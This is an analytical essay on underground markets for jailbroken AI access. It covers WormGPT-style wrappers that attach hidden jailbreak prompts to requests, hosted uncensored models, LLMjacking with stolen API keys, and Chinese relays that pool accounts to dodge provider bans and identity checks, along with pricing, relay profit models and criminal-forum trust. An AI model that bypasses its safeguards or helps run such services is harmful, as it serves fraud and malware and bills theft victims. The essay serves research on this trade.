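# Do underground markets for jailbroken AI access behave like other cybercrime-as-a-service markets?

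## What is sold, and how to compare the markets

Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools, infrastructure or labour to people who do not build their own. For example, a booter is a website that charges a fee to knock other websites offline by flooding them with traffic, so its customers do not need to know how to do this themselves. Other sellers rent out networks of hijacked computers or trade in stolen passwords. Since 2023, some sellers have offered access to an AI system that will answer requests its maker wants it to refuse.

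Cybercrime services developed from hacking as a hobby. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the hackers of the 1980s and early 1990s as a small group of enthusiasts who built their own tools. Later, a market developed in tools for beginners. These were hard to use, so a second business emerged in helping customers run them. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the result. The work then divided among specialists. Some break into networks and others rent out hijacked machines, while some of the people doing the daily work have almost no technical skill.

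Buyers and sellers meet on forums, where members build up a history under a pseudonym, and on dark web markets, which people can reach only through anonymity software such as Tor. Much of the trade also runs through channels on the messaging app Telegram. Buyers cannot sue a seller who cheats, so they rely on ratings, the seller's past posts and vouches, which are public endorsements by other members, sometimes given in return for a free copy.

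A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text or code in reply to written requests. A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sells access to its best models, which it runs on computers it owns or rents. People usually subscribe to a chat website, while software uses an API, an interface through which programs send requests and get replies. The provider bills API customers for the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in those requests and replies. Each customer identifies itself with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password, and anyone who has the key can spend the owner's money. A running model receives requests at an address called an inference endpoint. One endpoint serves many customers, so requests from criminals and legitimate customers arrive at the same address.

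Providers train their models to refuse certain tasks, such as writing ransomware, and add filters on top. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them without the maker's involvement. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered or trained so that it refuses little or nothing.

### Four goods under one name

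Headlines about "dark AI" cover at least four goods, and the differences between them affect how the market works more than brand names do.

A wrapper is a service that adds its own name, interface and hidden instructions to someone else's model. The seller's software adds a jailbreak to each customer's message and sends both to the model's provider. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, by Todd, describes a wrapper from August 2026 called Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that advertised to criminals on the open web and appeared in ordinary Google searches. Its operators denied using a jailbreak, but the security firm ThreatDown found that they were reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The provider runs the model, and the seller normally pays the provider's bill out of subscriptions. Some sellers do not cover that bill.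 *Hype vs. Reality*, by Sancho and Ciancaglini, cites a forum user who tested a $10 tool called Evil-GPT in 2023 and apparently had to supply an OpenAI key before it would work.

The seller of a hosted uncensored model runs an open-weight model on owned or rented machines and pays for the computing, with no provider behind the product and no safeguards left to bypass. Luciferus, described in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026), is probably of this kind. Its seller claimed the model was proprietary, but the security firm Sophos, whose research the article reports, thinks, with low confidence, that it is Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The attraction is durability, since a provider can patch a jailbreak but not a copy on somebody else's server. The drawback is lower quality. Forum members whom Hughes and colleagues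 studied turned to offline models after jailbreaks for the mainstream ones began to fail within days, but found them slower and generally far less useful.

A third good is a login, which may be a password, an API key, or a session token (the small file that keeps a browser signed in). It may also be an account that a fraudster opened under false details to collect free trial credit. Using or reselling stolen model access at the victim's expense is called LLMjacking, a practice that Sysdig, a cloud security firm, dates to May 2024. The provider runs the model as usual and bills the account's real owner. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that these bills have in some cases passed $100,000 in a day. With trial credit, the loss falls on whoever gave the credit away. The buyer avoids the provider's price and the link to a real identity, but a stolen Claude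 account still refuses the same requests as a paid one unless somebody adds a jailbreak.

Relays are middleman services that pass customers' requests to a model provider through accounts the relays hold. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them shadow APIs and counts only services that sell access on their own credentials, get around the provider's regional limits and do not publicly document their route to the provider. This definition excludes openly documented routing companies such as OpenRouter. A relay pays for the computing through its accounts, and some of those accounts are cheap without being stolen. For example, Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, corresponded with brokers who buy unused credits from startups and resell them. Relaying a request leaves the model's safeguards in place, at least if the relay sends it to the model it names.

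| Good | Who runs the model | Who pays for the computing | Are safeguards bypassed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper on a public model | Model provider | Usually the seller; sometimes the buyer or a theft victim | Yes, for as long as the jailbreak works |
| Hosted uncensored model | Seller | Seller | Nothing left to bypass |
| Stolen or fraudulently opened account or key | Model provider | Theft victim, or whoever gave the free credit | No, unless the buyer adds a jailbreak |
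| Discounted relay | Model provider, if the relay is honest | Relay, through accounts it bought, farmed or stole | Not by the relaying itself |

Some sellers combine these goods. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Jet Night offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month and that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys, which would make it a relay that sells stolen access. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) describes "Poison Claude", a service that allegedly used Amazon cloud credits to send its customers' requests to Anthropic's models. Researchers at the identity company Okta examined the service and could see almost 900 active users because of a configuration mistake. A wrapper can draw on the same supply, so it is safer to ask the table's three questions of each service than to trust its label.

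### Why relay traffic is a poor measure of demand for jailbreaks

Relays probably account for the large volumes, but most of the evidence about who buys suggests that demand is not mainly for unrestricted AI. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) read a Chinese forum where relay operators discuss their business and found three main uses, none of which requires a jailbreak: cheap tokens, getting around regional blocks, and distillation, which means training one's own model on the answers of a better one.

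OpenAI does not offer direct API access in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic forbids sales in unsupported regions. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of one office building in Beijing's Haidian district who spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment by WeChat or Alipay and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

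The customers that Zhang and colleagues found, academic researchers, are even less sinister. A doctoral student who cannot open an OpenAI account, for example, wants the same answers everybody else gets, including refusals. In the published code for papers from two leading 2024 AI conferences, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which used at least one relay. They then searched other public code for the relays' addresses, which led them to 17 services and 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

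Even on crime forums, people buy accounts partly to save money. Hughes and colleagues saw a lively resale of ordinary chatbot accounts there, with many members hitting their usage limits and looking for cheap premium access. Nobody seems to know how many relay or account customers also send jailbreaks.

### From WormGPT to the account trade

WormGPT, the product that gave the market its name, was on sale for about two months. A member of Hack Forums announced it in March 2023, began selling it in June, and stopped on 8 August, blaming press attention. The seller told the journalist Brian Krebs that it was a retrained version of GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, which would make it a hosted uncensored model. Sancho and Ciancaglini, who trace this history, judged it most likely the only real custom model advertised on the forum.

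Imitators appeared before it closed. From 22 July a Telegram channel advertised AI services for criminals, and within a week it was listing FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT. The offers had disappeared by August. Sancho and Ciancaglini found only promotional material and doubted that anyone could have built several custom models in that time. They guessed that the services were wrappers that sent jailbroken requests through stolen accounts. For *Malla*, the first systematic study of the trade, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service, but none of the sellers gave them access.

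Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of specialised criminal models has fallen since early 2024, largely replaced by talk of jailbreaking mainstream models. But in October 2024 and February 2025, two different accounts on BreachForums, a forum that police have repeatedly taken down, offered new versions of WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, and the other on Grok. Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks, whose findings appear in The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, said that xAI could in theory recognise the hidden instructions and revoke the Grok seller's keys, but that the other seller could host Mixtral privately because it is open-weight.

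WormGPT 4 followed, going on sale about 27 September 2025. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 571 subscribers to its Telegram channel. Its developers would not confirm or deny which model or method they used. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) treats the name as a sort of generic trademark and reports that the modern variants share no code with the original. Unrelated sellers have used the WormGPT name every year from 2023 to 2026, so the brand's survival is not evidence that individual sellers last.

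In 2026 the reporting, and perhaps the trade, shifted to access itself. Wrappers still appeared. In July, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) described a commercial attack tool that a Russian-speaking seller called Trim had built on jailbroken Claude models. But in the autumn Okta published a study of the black market in accounts, which were sold at discounts of 70 to 90 per cent, and then Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covered the underground markets for stolen model access. Hughes and colleagues also noticed a marked rise after January in sellers who defrauded buyers by pretending to resell Claude. On 1 December, experts in Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) said, as they could have in the summer of 2023, that buyers of special "hacking" AIs on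 the dark web are overpaying for ordinary, safe models.

### What it would mean for the markets to behave alike

"Alike" is loose enough to fit almost any finding, so it helps to commit to expectations that could turn out false.

If reputation works in markets for jailbroken AI access as it is supposed to in older criminal markets, sellers with many vouches and a long history should deliver the promised model more often than newcomers. Researchers could test this by buying from both kinds of seller and checking what they receive. If well-reviewed sellers cheat as often as unknown ones, the markets differ in this respect. A lot of cheating overall would not be enough to show a difference, because it is common in the older markets too.

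Sales should also be concentrated, with a few long-lasting sellers making most of them while many small ones come and go. Checking this requires sales or customer numbers for each seller, and a way to tell whether the same people still run a service a year later. A brand name is not reliable evidence of that, as the WormGPT case shows.

Finally, closures should displace trade more than they end it. When police or a provider shut down a seller, total activity should dip and then recover as customers move to other sellers or switch methods. A lasting fall in total activity would count against this prediction. So would customers moving to free tools and no longer buying, although that would also be a kind of displacement. The test is difficult because it requires measuring the whole market before and after a closure, and if sellers only move to private channels, outsiders will see the closure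 as a success.

The answer may depend on which good is sold. A booter's operator needs servers and customers but does not need one particular company's permission for every attack. The seller of a hosted uncensored model is in much the same position. Wrappers, stolen accounts and relays all depend on a provider that receives each request and can close the account behind it. If that dependence changes how the market behaves, the expectations about durable sellers and recovery after closures should fail first for those three goods and hold up best for the uncensored models.

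### How far to trust the sources

Peer-reviewed measurement is the strongest evidence, but there is little of it. Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine markets and forums, filtered them by software and then by hand to 25 relevant ones, and identified 14 services. They obtained and inspected nine of these services, two as free copies and seven by purchase. This is about as direct as such work gets, but the sample is small and dates from 2023, when the models, safeguards and sellers were all different. The audit by Zhang and colleagues is newer and equally direct, but it describes what academics buy, because they found their relays through researchers' public code.

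Forum datasets offer breadth rather than depth. Hughes and colleagues selected 97,895 threads on AI, dated November 2022 to December 2025, from CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts. They read and coded about 3,200 of the threads, and later extended the sample to July 2026. Forum members have less reason than a vendor to exaggerate the threat, and the archive shows change over time. But it records discussions, and sales can happen in private messages. The researchers acknowledge that people who use these tools well may prefer to keep quiet about it. Their sorting software also assigned no topic to 43.7 per cent of the threads on known AI boards, so the trends are more reliable than the counts.

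Court filings can supply names, payment records and messages between partners, which neither of these can. But they cover only the people somebody caught and chose to pursue, and until a court has ruled, they give one side's account.

Most of what is known about the trade since 2024 comes from security firms, which sell protection against it. Hughes and colleagues call such reports "far from objective sources of primary data", because their authors gain by presenting a small experiment as a major phenomenon. Unit 42 described WormGPT 4 in alarmed terms, but Andy Piazza, who directs its threat intelligence work, told CyberScoop (*Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’*) that in the company's own tests most of the malware such models write was easy to detect. Lenhard, the main source on the relay trade, works on products against token fraud, and Google sells both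 security services and models.

The firms' work is still useful. They see break-ins and bills that academics do not, and their reports are usually reliable enough for a date, a price or the text of an advertisement. The reports are weak evidence of how common something is or how much harm it does, and repetition does not strengthen them. The articles by David and Sugue, for example, both retell a single Google report. A firm's statement deserves more credit when it undercuts the firm's own sales pitch. Rapid7 has good reason to play up the market, yet it calls criminal AI volatile, uneven and "heavily exposed to hype".

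## How access to a jailbroken model is produced, priced and resold

A buyer might pay $60 a month for a wrapper and ask it to write a phishing email. The money and the request go to different places almost immediately.

Buyers pay the storefront, usually in cryptocurrency. Of the 2023 sellers that Lin and colleagues studied, three had shops on platforms with a cryptocurrency checkout, and a fourth used Netlify, an ordinary web host. Hosts and payment companies can drop a seller they find out about. That stops new sales until the seller opens another shop, but customers who have already paid can keep using the service.

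The request goes to the seller's own server, which adds the jailbreak and chooses an account to send both through. If the account belongs to a supplier, part of the $60 goes to that supplier. Some sellers also route traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, which hides the server's location. Such a company could cut the seller off, but may choose not to. After Okta reported Poison Claude, the discount Claude service, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the service's main site. As of 16 July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act against a second domain that the service used to receive customers' requests.

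Next the request reaches the model provider, or a cloud company such as Amazon that offers the provider's models. The provider checks the key, runs its filters, generates an answer and charges the account. It can refuse the request, revoke the key or close the account, and sellers of access to its models cannot bypass it. The bill goes to the seller or, if the key is stolen, to the key's owner, who can also revoke the key but only after noticing the theft. Unit 42 points out that providers bill periodically and often set no limit on usage, so a thief may use an enormous number of tokens before the victim sees an invoice.

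The answer travels back the same way, and the seller can read, store or change it. Buyers who use such a service to hide from the provider therefore expose themselves to the seller.

When a seller hosts an uncensored model, a buyer's request goes no further than the seller's machines. The only outsiders who can easily interrupt it are the companies that rent out those machines or connect them to the internet.

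### What the sellers of 2023 were selling

*Malla* is still the best account of how sellers produced this access. Lin and colleagues identified 14 commercial services from 11 vendors, using listings from the end of November 2022 to mid-October 2023. They separately found 198 projects on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where people publish chatbots by writing instructions on top of an existing model.

The researchers had nine of the commercial services to examine. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which showed the OpenAI model each one called. XXXGPT ran on Poe, where its page listed the model. For services with their own websites, the researchers monitored the traffic between the browser and the server. EscapeGPT's traffic contained the model name GPT-3.5 and a label for the jailbreak.

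In three cases the researchers did not consider such clues conclusive, so they also compared the services' answers with those of known models. They gave 20 malicious prompts to six candidate models, six times at each of 21 randomness settings, and trained a neural network on the 15,114 answers to recognise which model had written each one. In testing, it had a precision and recall of 0.87, so it was wrong roughly one time in eight. It matched DarkGPT to OpenAI's Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT to an open-weight model called Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. The classifier can choose only among the six models, so it would misattribute answers from any other, but its matches agreed with the traffic and the sellers' own statements.

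OpenAI's models powered six of the seven services for which Lin and colleagues name a model. The study's other two services, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were jailbreak prompts. Lin and colleagues class the Davinci models as uncensored because they answered without filtering, but that label makes the sellers look more independent than they were. OpenAI still ran those models, and three of the services stopped working when it withdrew them.

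The 198 public projects were free to use. Lin and colleagues searched Poe and FlowGPT for relevant keywords, narrowed 749 results to 571 with software that flags not-safe-for-work text, and tried malicious prompts on each. They counted a project if at least one of three attempts at a prompt produced usable code, a readable email or a working web page. This is a lenient test, since a chatbot that usually refuses can pass it. The projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, against 3,850 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects. Some of that use may have been sexual role-play, given how the projects were selected, though Lin and colleagues find the figure alarming. Jailbreaks were easy to come by, so a seller who charged $100 a month was competing with free chatbots.

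Prices varied a lot. Most services charged by the month, from about $65 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BLACKHATGPT. DarkGPT sold 50 messages for 78 cents. WolfGPT charged a one-time fee of $150 and Evil-GPT one of $10, though Evil-GPT's buyers apparently also had to supply their own API key. CodeGPT and MakerGPT each cost ten "bytes", the internal currency of Hack Forums. Lin and colleagues saw no clear relation between price and performance in the services they obtained.

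Lin and colleagues estimate that WormGPT brought in $28,325 in under two months, which is almost certainly too high. They traced 27 payments to a Bitcoin address and 57 to an Ethereum address between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The payments totalled 0.2414 bitcoin, which they value at $26,783, and 2.41 ether, which they value at $1,542. But those are roughly the prices of one whole bitcoin and one whole ether in the autumn of 2023. At those prices, the seller received about $10,200. That is close to what 84 payments at WormGPT's listed price of €109 a month would have come to, about $10,000.

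The most famous product in this market seems to have taken in less than $6,000 a month before costs. Payments kept arriving for five weeks after the seller announced its closure. Some of the money may have come from people who, like the researchers, paid and received nothing.

### From jailbreaks to accounts

The models behind these services have changed since 2023. Lin and colleagues tested 22 programs that the 2023 services had written to exploit two known security flaws, and none of them worked. In the summer of 2026, Poison Claude was selling access to Claude Opus 4.8. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security firm Bitsight, which found that by October stolen keys were powering an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. Such a tool keeps sending requests without anyone typing, so it can use far more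 tokens than a person chatting. Token prices therefore matter much more to its user than they did to someone who wanted a phishing email in 2023.

Providers now also look harder at who their users are, as well as at what they ask. Enforcement was lax in 2023, and a demonstration copy of XXXGPT that plainly broke Poe's rules stayed on the site from July until at least the following March. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes Anthropic's current restrictions on customers. Registration requires a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. In September 2025, the company also barred any business more than half owned by companies in unsupported regions. Since April 2026, it has asked some users for a government identity document and a live selfie.

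Jailbreaks for mainstream models now fail so quickly that a wrapper's seller has to keep finding new jailbreaks as well as new accounts, while a relay needs only the accounts. A long chain of specialists has developed to supply accounts, and a seller of jailbroken access can draw on the same supply, as the group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 did with stolen keys.

### The resale chain in 2026

In his June investigation for the company Vectoral, Lenhard divides the Chinese trade into four layers. Merchants in the top layer sell bulk-registered accounts and virtual payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. Qian adds foreign phone number services and agents who travel to poorer countries to recruit people to complete the identity checks. Her evidence for the agents comes from informal conversations and desk research, so it shows at most that the practice exists.

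Their customers are account pools, which combine dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single address and switch to another account when a provider flags one. Some of the accounts are with consumer apps built on the providers' models rather than with the providers themselves, and some pools send requests through companies' customer-support chatbots.

Relays buy from pools and sell to the public. They add a Chinese-language website, billing and customer support on WeChat, and they compete on price. Almost every relay that Lenhard examined runs on one of two free, open-source programs, which ordinary companies use to share their accounts among staff. The software takes each request, picks a key, forwards the request and deducts the cost from the customer's balance, so starting a relay doesn't require writing much code.

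The retail buyers are mostly developers and small companies. Some are resellers who buy in bulk and sell to individuals on the shopping site Taobao. Lenhard says many operators run both a pool and a relay, though Qian says almost nobody runs the entire chain.

The accounts come from several sources, and Okta's two studies are most informative about free credit. Poison Claude advertises that it exploits bonuses such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers. It pools the accounts that receive these bonuses and charges customers 5 to 15 per cent of the official price per token. It also sells monthly plans with unlimited tokens but a fixed number of prompts. Okta found an exposed counter showing 881 users, 872 of them active. An activity rate of 99 per cent is hard to believe under any strict definition, so this is probably closer to a count of open accounts than of weekly users. A rival,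 Ecomagent, also exposed its user count, which was under 1,000.

Ecomagent attributes its discounts to startup credits. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic offers up to $100,000. A sample answer in Ecomagent's documentation contained an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but Okta found no such identifier when it tested the service.

In his August follow-up, Lenhard found brokers and marketplaces selling startups' unused credits at 30 to 80 per cent off. One broker said his account could spend $100,000 a day. He offered an address to send requests to but would not hand over keys, and he asked for payment only after the customer had used an agreed amount. Lenhard guesses that the sites he looked at together offer tens of millions of dollars' worth of credits.

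Qian describes other pools in which operators buy a flat-rate $200 monthly plan and split it among several customers. They do this because a subscriber who uses the whole allowance gets tokens that would cost far more than $200 at the official API price.

Some access is stolen. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, analysed a file of data that malware had copied from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It contained thousands of valid session tokens for AI and other technology companies, and dozens of working API keys. Unit 42 has seen relays use stolen credentials within minutes, and in one case the charges came to nearly $1 million. Kirk mentions a bill of the same size in very similar words, so the two may be the same case. He also reports that a software architect received an unexpected bill for $25,000.

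Nobody knows what share of the supply each source provides. Unit 42 argues that many relays turn to stolen credentials because buying tokens at full price and reselling them at a discount loses money. It does lose money, but that doesn't establish that many relays use stolen credentials, since they can also get tokens below full price through free credits, split subscriptions and brokers, none of which require a stolen key. Unit 42's business is responding to break-ins, so the relays it sees are the ones that use stolen keys.

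Measures of the whole trade are rough too. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks get a combined 3.6 million visits a month, but a visit doesn't necessarily lead to a purchase. Markovic (2026), *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives a count of over 10,800 in its summary, and it is unclear how that relates to the 80,000 in the headline. The count of six resellers in one Beijing office building comes from The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which got it from a single occupant of the building. Lenhard's main source for how the business works was one thread on a Chinese forum, although he collected the prices himself.

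### How cheap is cheap?

Lenhard's most striking example is a package that offers $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or around $60 at about seven yuan to the dollar. The buyer pays less than 2 cents per dollar of usage, a discount of about 98 per cent. Lenhard wrongly converts this to "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", when $1 buys about $55 of usage and 0.13 is the price in yuan of each dollar of credit. The discount is in line with the rest of his data. Among the 49 relays he tracks, the median discount is 97.8 per cent at the cheapest and 94.1 per cent at the tenth cheapest.

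Other sources report smaller discounts. Qian gives a usual price of one yuan, or about 14 cents, per dollar of tokens.

| Offer | Price as a share of the official price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unused startup credits | 20–70% | Lenhard |
| Grey-market subscriptions and accounts | 10–30% | Okta, Kirk |
| Typical Chinese relay | About 14% | Qian |
| Poison Claude | 5–15% | Okta |
| Ten cheapest relays tracked | 2–6% | Lenhard |

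These advertised prices are for different things, so they are only roughly comparable. An advertised price is also accurate only if the relay delivers the model it names and counts tokens honestly, and some relays do neither.

### What an account has to earn

A relay that divides a $200 subscription among customers can get around $4,000 worth of tokens a month from it at official prices, according to one commenter's estimate in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a LessWrong forum discussion. Spread evenly over 30 days, that is $133 a day. If the relay charges 10 per cent of the official price and sells everything, the account brings in $13.33 for each day it stays active.

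Profit per account = (daily revenue × days the account lasts) − price of the account

| Price of the account | Banned after 3 days | Banned after 15 days | Lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | −$160 | $0 | +$200 |
| $40 | $0 | +$160 | +$360 |
| $5 | +$35 | +$195 | +$395 |

Only the $4,000 comes from the discussion. The other figures are assumptions, and the cheaper rows also assume that the relay can get an account with the same allowance at a lower price, for example from someone who paid with a stolen card. The example leaves out staff, refunds and idle time. If customers use only half the allowance, the $200 account has to last the full 30 days to break even.

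A relay's profit depends on how much an account costs for each day it lasts. One $200 account that lasts a month earns the same profit as five $40 accounts that last six days each, so suppliers have a reason to advertise how long their accounts last. One seller whom Okta contacted wanted $40 for a newly created account with an AI video service, and argued that it was better than a hacked one because it was less likely to get shut down. He was lying about what the account included, and BreachForums had banned him for fraud. A supplier who promises to replace a relay's dead accounts takes on some of the risk of a ban.

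If $200 buys $4,000 worth of tokens, as in this example, an honest relay that relies on these subscriptions will lose money if it charges less than 5 per cent of the official price, even if the provider never bans anyone. The same commenter estimates that an OpenAI subscription yields more than $5,000 worth of tokens, which lowers the minimum price to just under 4 per cent. The five cheapest relays on Lenhard's list charge between 2.2 and 3.7 per cent. Unless the commenter's estimates are far too low, these relays must have a cheaper source of accounts, deliver less than they advertise or make money in some other way.

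A relay could also make money by selling its customers' data. It can keep every prompt and answer, and records of a strong model solving real programming problems are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have claimed that relays sell cheap tokens only to attract customers and make their actual profit from the logs. Qian, who reports these claims, says nobody has verified whether relays sell logs systematically, or to whom.

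Free credit works differently, because the allowance is small and runs out. At Poison Claude's rates, reselling Amazon's $100 bonus brings in $5 to $15. The service would lose money if it paid more than that for an account, unless it also claimed a second $100 that Amazon gives customers who complete certain tasks. It needs a steady stream of new accounts at a few dollars each, which is only practical if somebody automates the registrations. Kirk reports that an AI video company with a free trial received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses in about a month.

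A stolen key may have no fixed allowance. A relay that sold $1 million worth of stolen usage at 10 per cent of the official price would take in $100,000, about ten times WormGPT's likely revenue, but it would take in only $50 if the key had a $500 spending limit.

### Costs compared with booters and malware

Malware authors do most of their work before the first sale. They must keep changing the program as antivirus products start to detect it, but an extra customer costs them almost nothing. A booter's operator pays for attack capacity, either rented servers or access to hijacked machines. Most of that cost stays the same each month however many attacks customers launch, until the capacity runs out.

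Wrappers and relays are cheap to build because the gateway software is free and people have often given jailbreaks away. But each request uses computing that somebody has to pay for, so costs rise with use. A heavy user on a flat monthly plan can cost the seller more than the subscription brings in, which may be why Poison Claude limits the number of prompts.

Prices for AI services are hard to compare with prices for malware. Lin and colleagues conclude that AI is the cheaper way to get malicious code, because the AI services cost at most $199 while a computer worm called Charybdis sold for $399. But the $399 was for a finished program, and the $199 was for one month of BLACKHATGPT. Two months would have cost about as much as the worm, and the researchers never received the BLACKHATGPT access they paid for.

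A relay that runs on stolen keys avoids most of the cost of each request, so nearly all of its revenue is profit, as it is for a malware seller. Unlike a malware file, which can be sold repeatedly, a stolen key becomes worthless once its owner revokes it. The older trade in stolen accounts and payment cards is a closer match, because those also lose their value when the victim notices the theft. One difference is that the model provider also monitors accounts and can close even those that were not stolen.

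The seller of a hosted uncensored model has costs much like those of a booter (a DDoS-for-hire service). The machines cost the same each month whether there are ten customers or a hundred, so this seller needs regular subscribers more than a supply of fresh accounts.

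## How criminal markets get strangers to trade

A customer of any of these services usually pays first, often in a currency that no bank can recover. If the seller delivers nothing, no court will hear the complaint. The customer knows the seller only by a nickname, which the seller can quickly change. Criminals who cheat other criminals this way are common enough to have a name, "rippers".

It is not obvious why anybody buys under these conditions, and a well-known economic argument implies that they should stop.

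### The lemons argument

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad goods can drive out good ones when sellers know the quality and buyers don't. His example was used cars, where a bad car is called a "lemon". Buyers who can't spot a lemon will pay only what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owner of a good car, who keeps it off the market. The average quality then falls, and buyers offer even less.

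Suppose sellers value their stolen accounts at anywhere from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and buyers value each account at 50% more than its seller does. Every account ought to sell. But at a price of $100, the average account on offer is worth $50 to its seller and $75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $100. At $75, the owners of the best quarter withdraw, and the average remaining account is worth only $56.25 to a buyer. At any price, the accounts on offer are worth on average only three quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades.

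In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio applied this argument to the public chat channels where people sold stolen card numbers and phishing kits in the 2000s. They thought it fitted these goods better than it fits used cars. A seller can sell the same card number to several buyers, who race each other to empty the account. A phishing kit can hide a back door that also sends the stolen passwords to the kit's author.

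For *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants*, Franklin, Paxson and colleagues studied seven months of logs from one such market. Herley and Florêncio cite their finding that 22 per cent of the card numbers posted there failed a simple arithmetic check that every real card number passes. The market's commands for checking whether a card was valid did not work, and may have existed to let the administrator collect the numbers people typed in.

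Rippers act as a tax on every purchase, and Herley and Florêncio estimated how high it might be. They start from a survey in which the typical stolen card led to $350 of fraud, and assume that banks stop 90 per cent of it, which leaves $35. If a card sells for $3.50 and buyers insist on doubling their money, they need an average of $7 back per card. One good card in five is enough to provide that, so rippers could be selling the other 80 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the assumption about banks. The rippers' share falls to 60 per cent if banks stop 95 per cent of the fraud, and to zero if they stop 98 per cent.

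The argument's more useful prediction is that organised groups would deal mainly with partners they know, because returning to an honest seller avoids the tax. That would leave the open channels to newcomers, people selling things they can't use themselves, and rippers. Herley and Florêncio also pointed out that none of the market studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale. Estimates of the trade's size were sums of advertised prices.

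### A forum that failed and one that worked

The tools that criminals sell work at least some of the time, and they do real damage. Allodi, Corradin and Massacci conclude from this in *Then and Now* that some markets must have found a way around the lemons problem. They thought the answer was the move from chat channels to forums, where members register, build up a history and answer to moderators, and they compared two such forums.

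Carders.de was a German forum for stolen cards and other illegal goods. Hackers leaked its database in 2010, giving researchers a year of posts and private messages and each member's reputation score at the time of the leak. The forum had ratings, ranks, moderators and an inner market that was supposed to require 150 posts and four months' membership. Hardly any of these safeguards worked. Most people in the inner market had started posting there before they reached 150 posts, and banned users had higher reputation scores than members in good standing. The 205 members banned as rippers (scammers) had received about as many trade enquiries as everyone else, so buyers evidently couldn't tell them apart from other members.

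Allodi and colleagues conclude that bad users were inflating their own ratings. That is probably part of the explanation, but the database has no history of the scores, so some of the banned members may have earned good ratings honestly and then used them to cheat people. The lemons argument in its purest form predicts no trade at all, but people kept trading even on this badly run forum. Of 50 private conversations that the researchers read, 43 were about a trade and 27 ended in a deal.

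The other forum, which the researchers call HackMarket.ru to hide its identity, was a Russian market for malware and hacking tools. They joined it undercover in 2011 and were still there in 2014. It had much the same mechanisms as Carders.de, but its administrators enforced them. Higher-ranked members generally had higher reputation scores, and known scammers had low ones. Buyers often said they had checked a seller with the administrators or looked for the seller's name on the forum's blacklist.

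The evidence for HackMarket.ru is thinner because the researchers had no copy of its database and could not read private messages. They relied on what members said in public and on a few disputes. The comparison also covers only two forums, which sold different things. Still, it casts doubt on the ideas that criminal markets must fail and that a forum can fix the problem just by adding a reputation score.

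### The devices, and how people game them

Several studies have examined which devices buyers respond to. Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011) used leaked data from six forums in *An analysis of underground forums*. They mapped members' social networks from posts, private messages, friend lists and registration records, but had no record of the trades themselves.

Holt, Smirnova and Hutchings (2016), in *Examining signals of trust in criminal markets online*, looked instead at what buyers said afterwards. They tested which features of advertisements for stolen card data went with more positive comments, using 1,889 threads dated 2007 to 2012 from six forums, four in English and two in Russian. About 78 per cent of the advertisements got no specific feedback. The study can also show only which sellers received praise, and sellers can write praise themselves.

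**Ratings.** A seller can open extra accounts to leave good reviews for themselves or bad ones for competitors. HackMarket.ru limited this by letting only members with more than 30 posts rate others, and by capping the points they could give each day. These rules make faking slower, but a patient seller can still do it. Holt and colleagues found that each additional negative comment was associated with about 27 per cent more positive ones. Busy sellers may simply collect more of both, or rippers may be burying complaints under fake praise. The data are consistent with both explanations.

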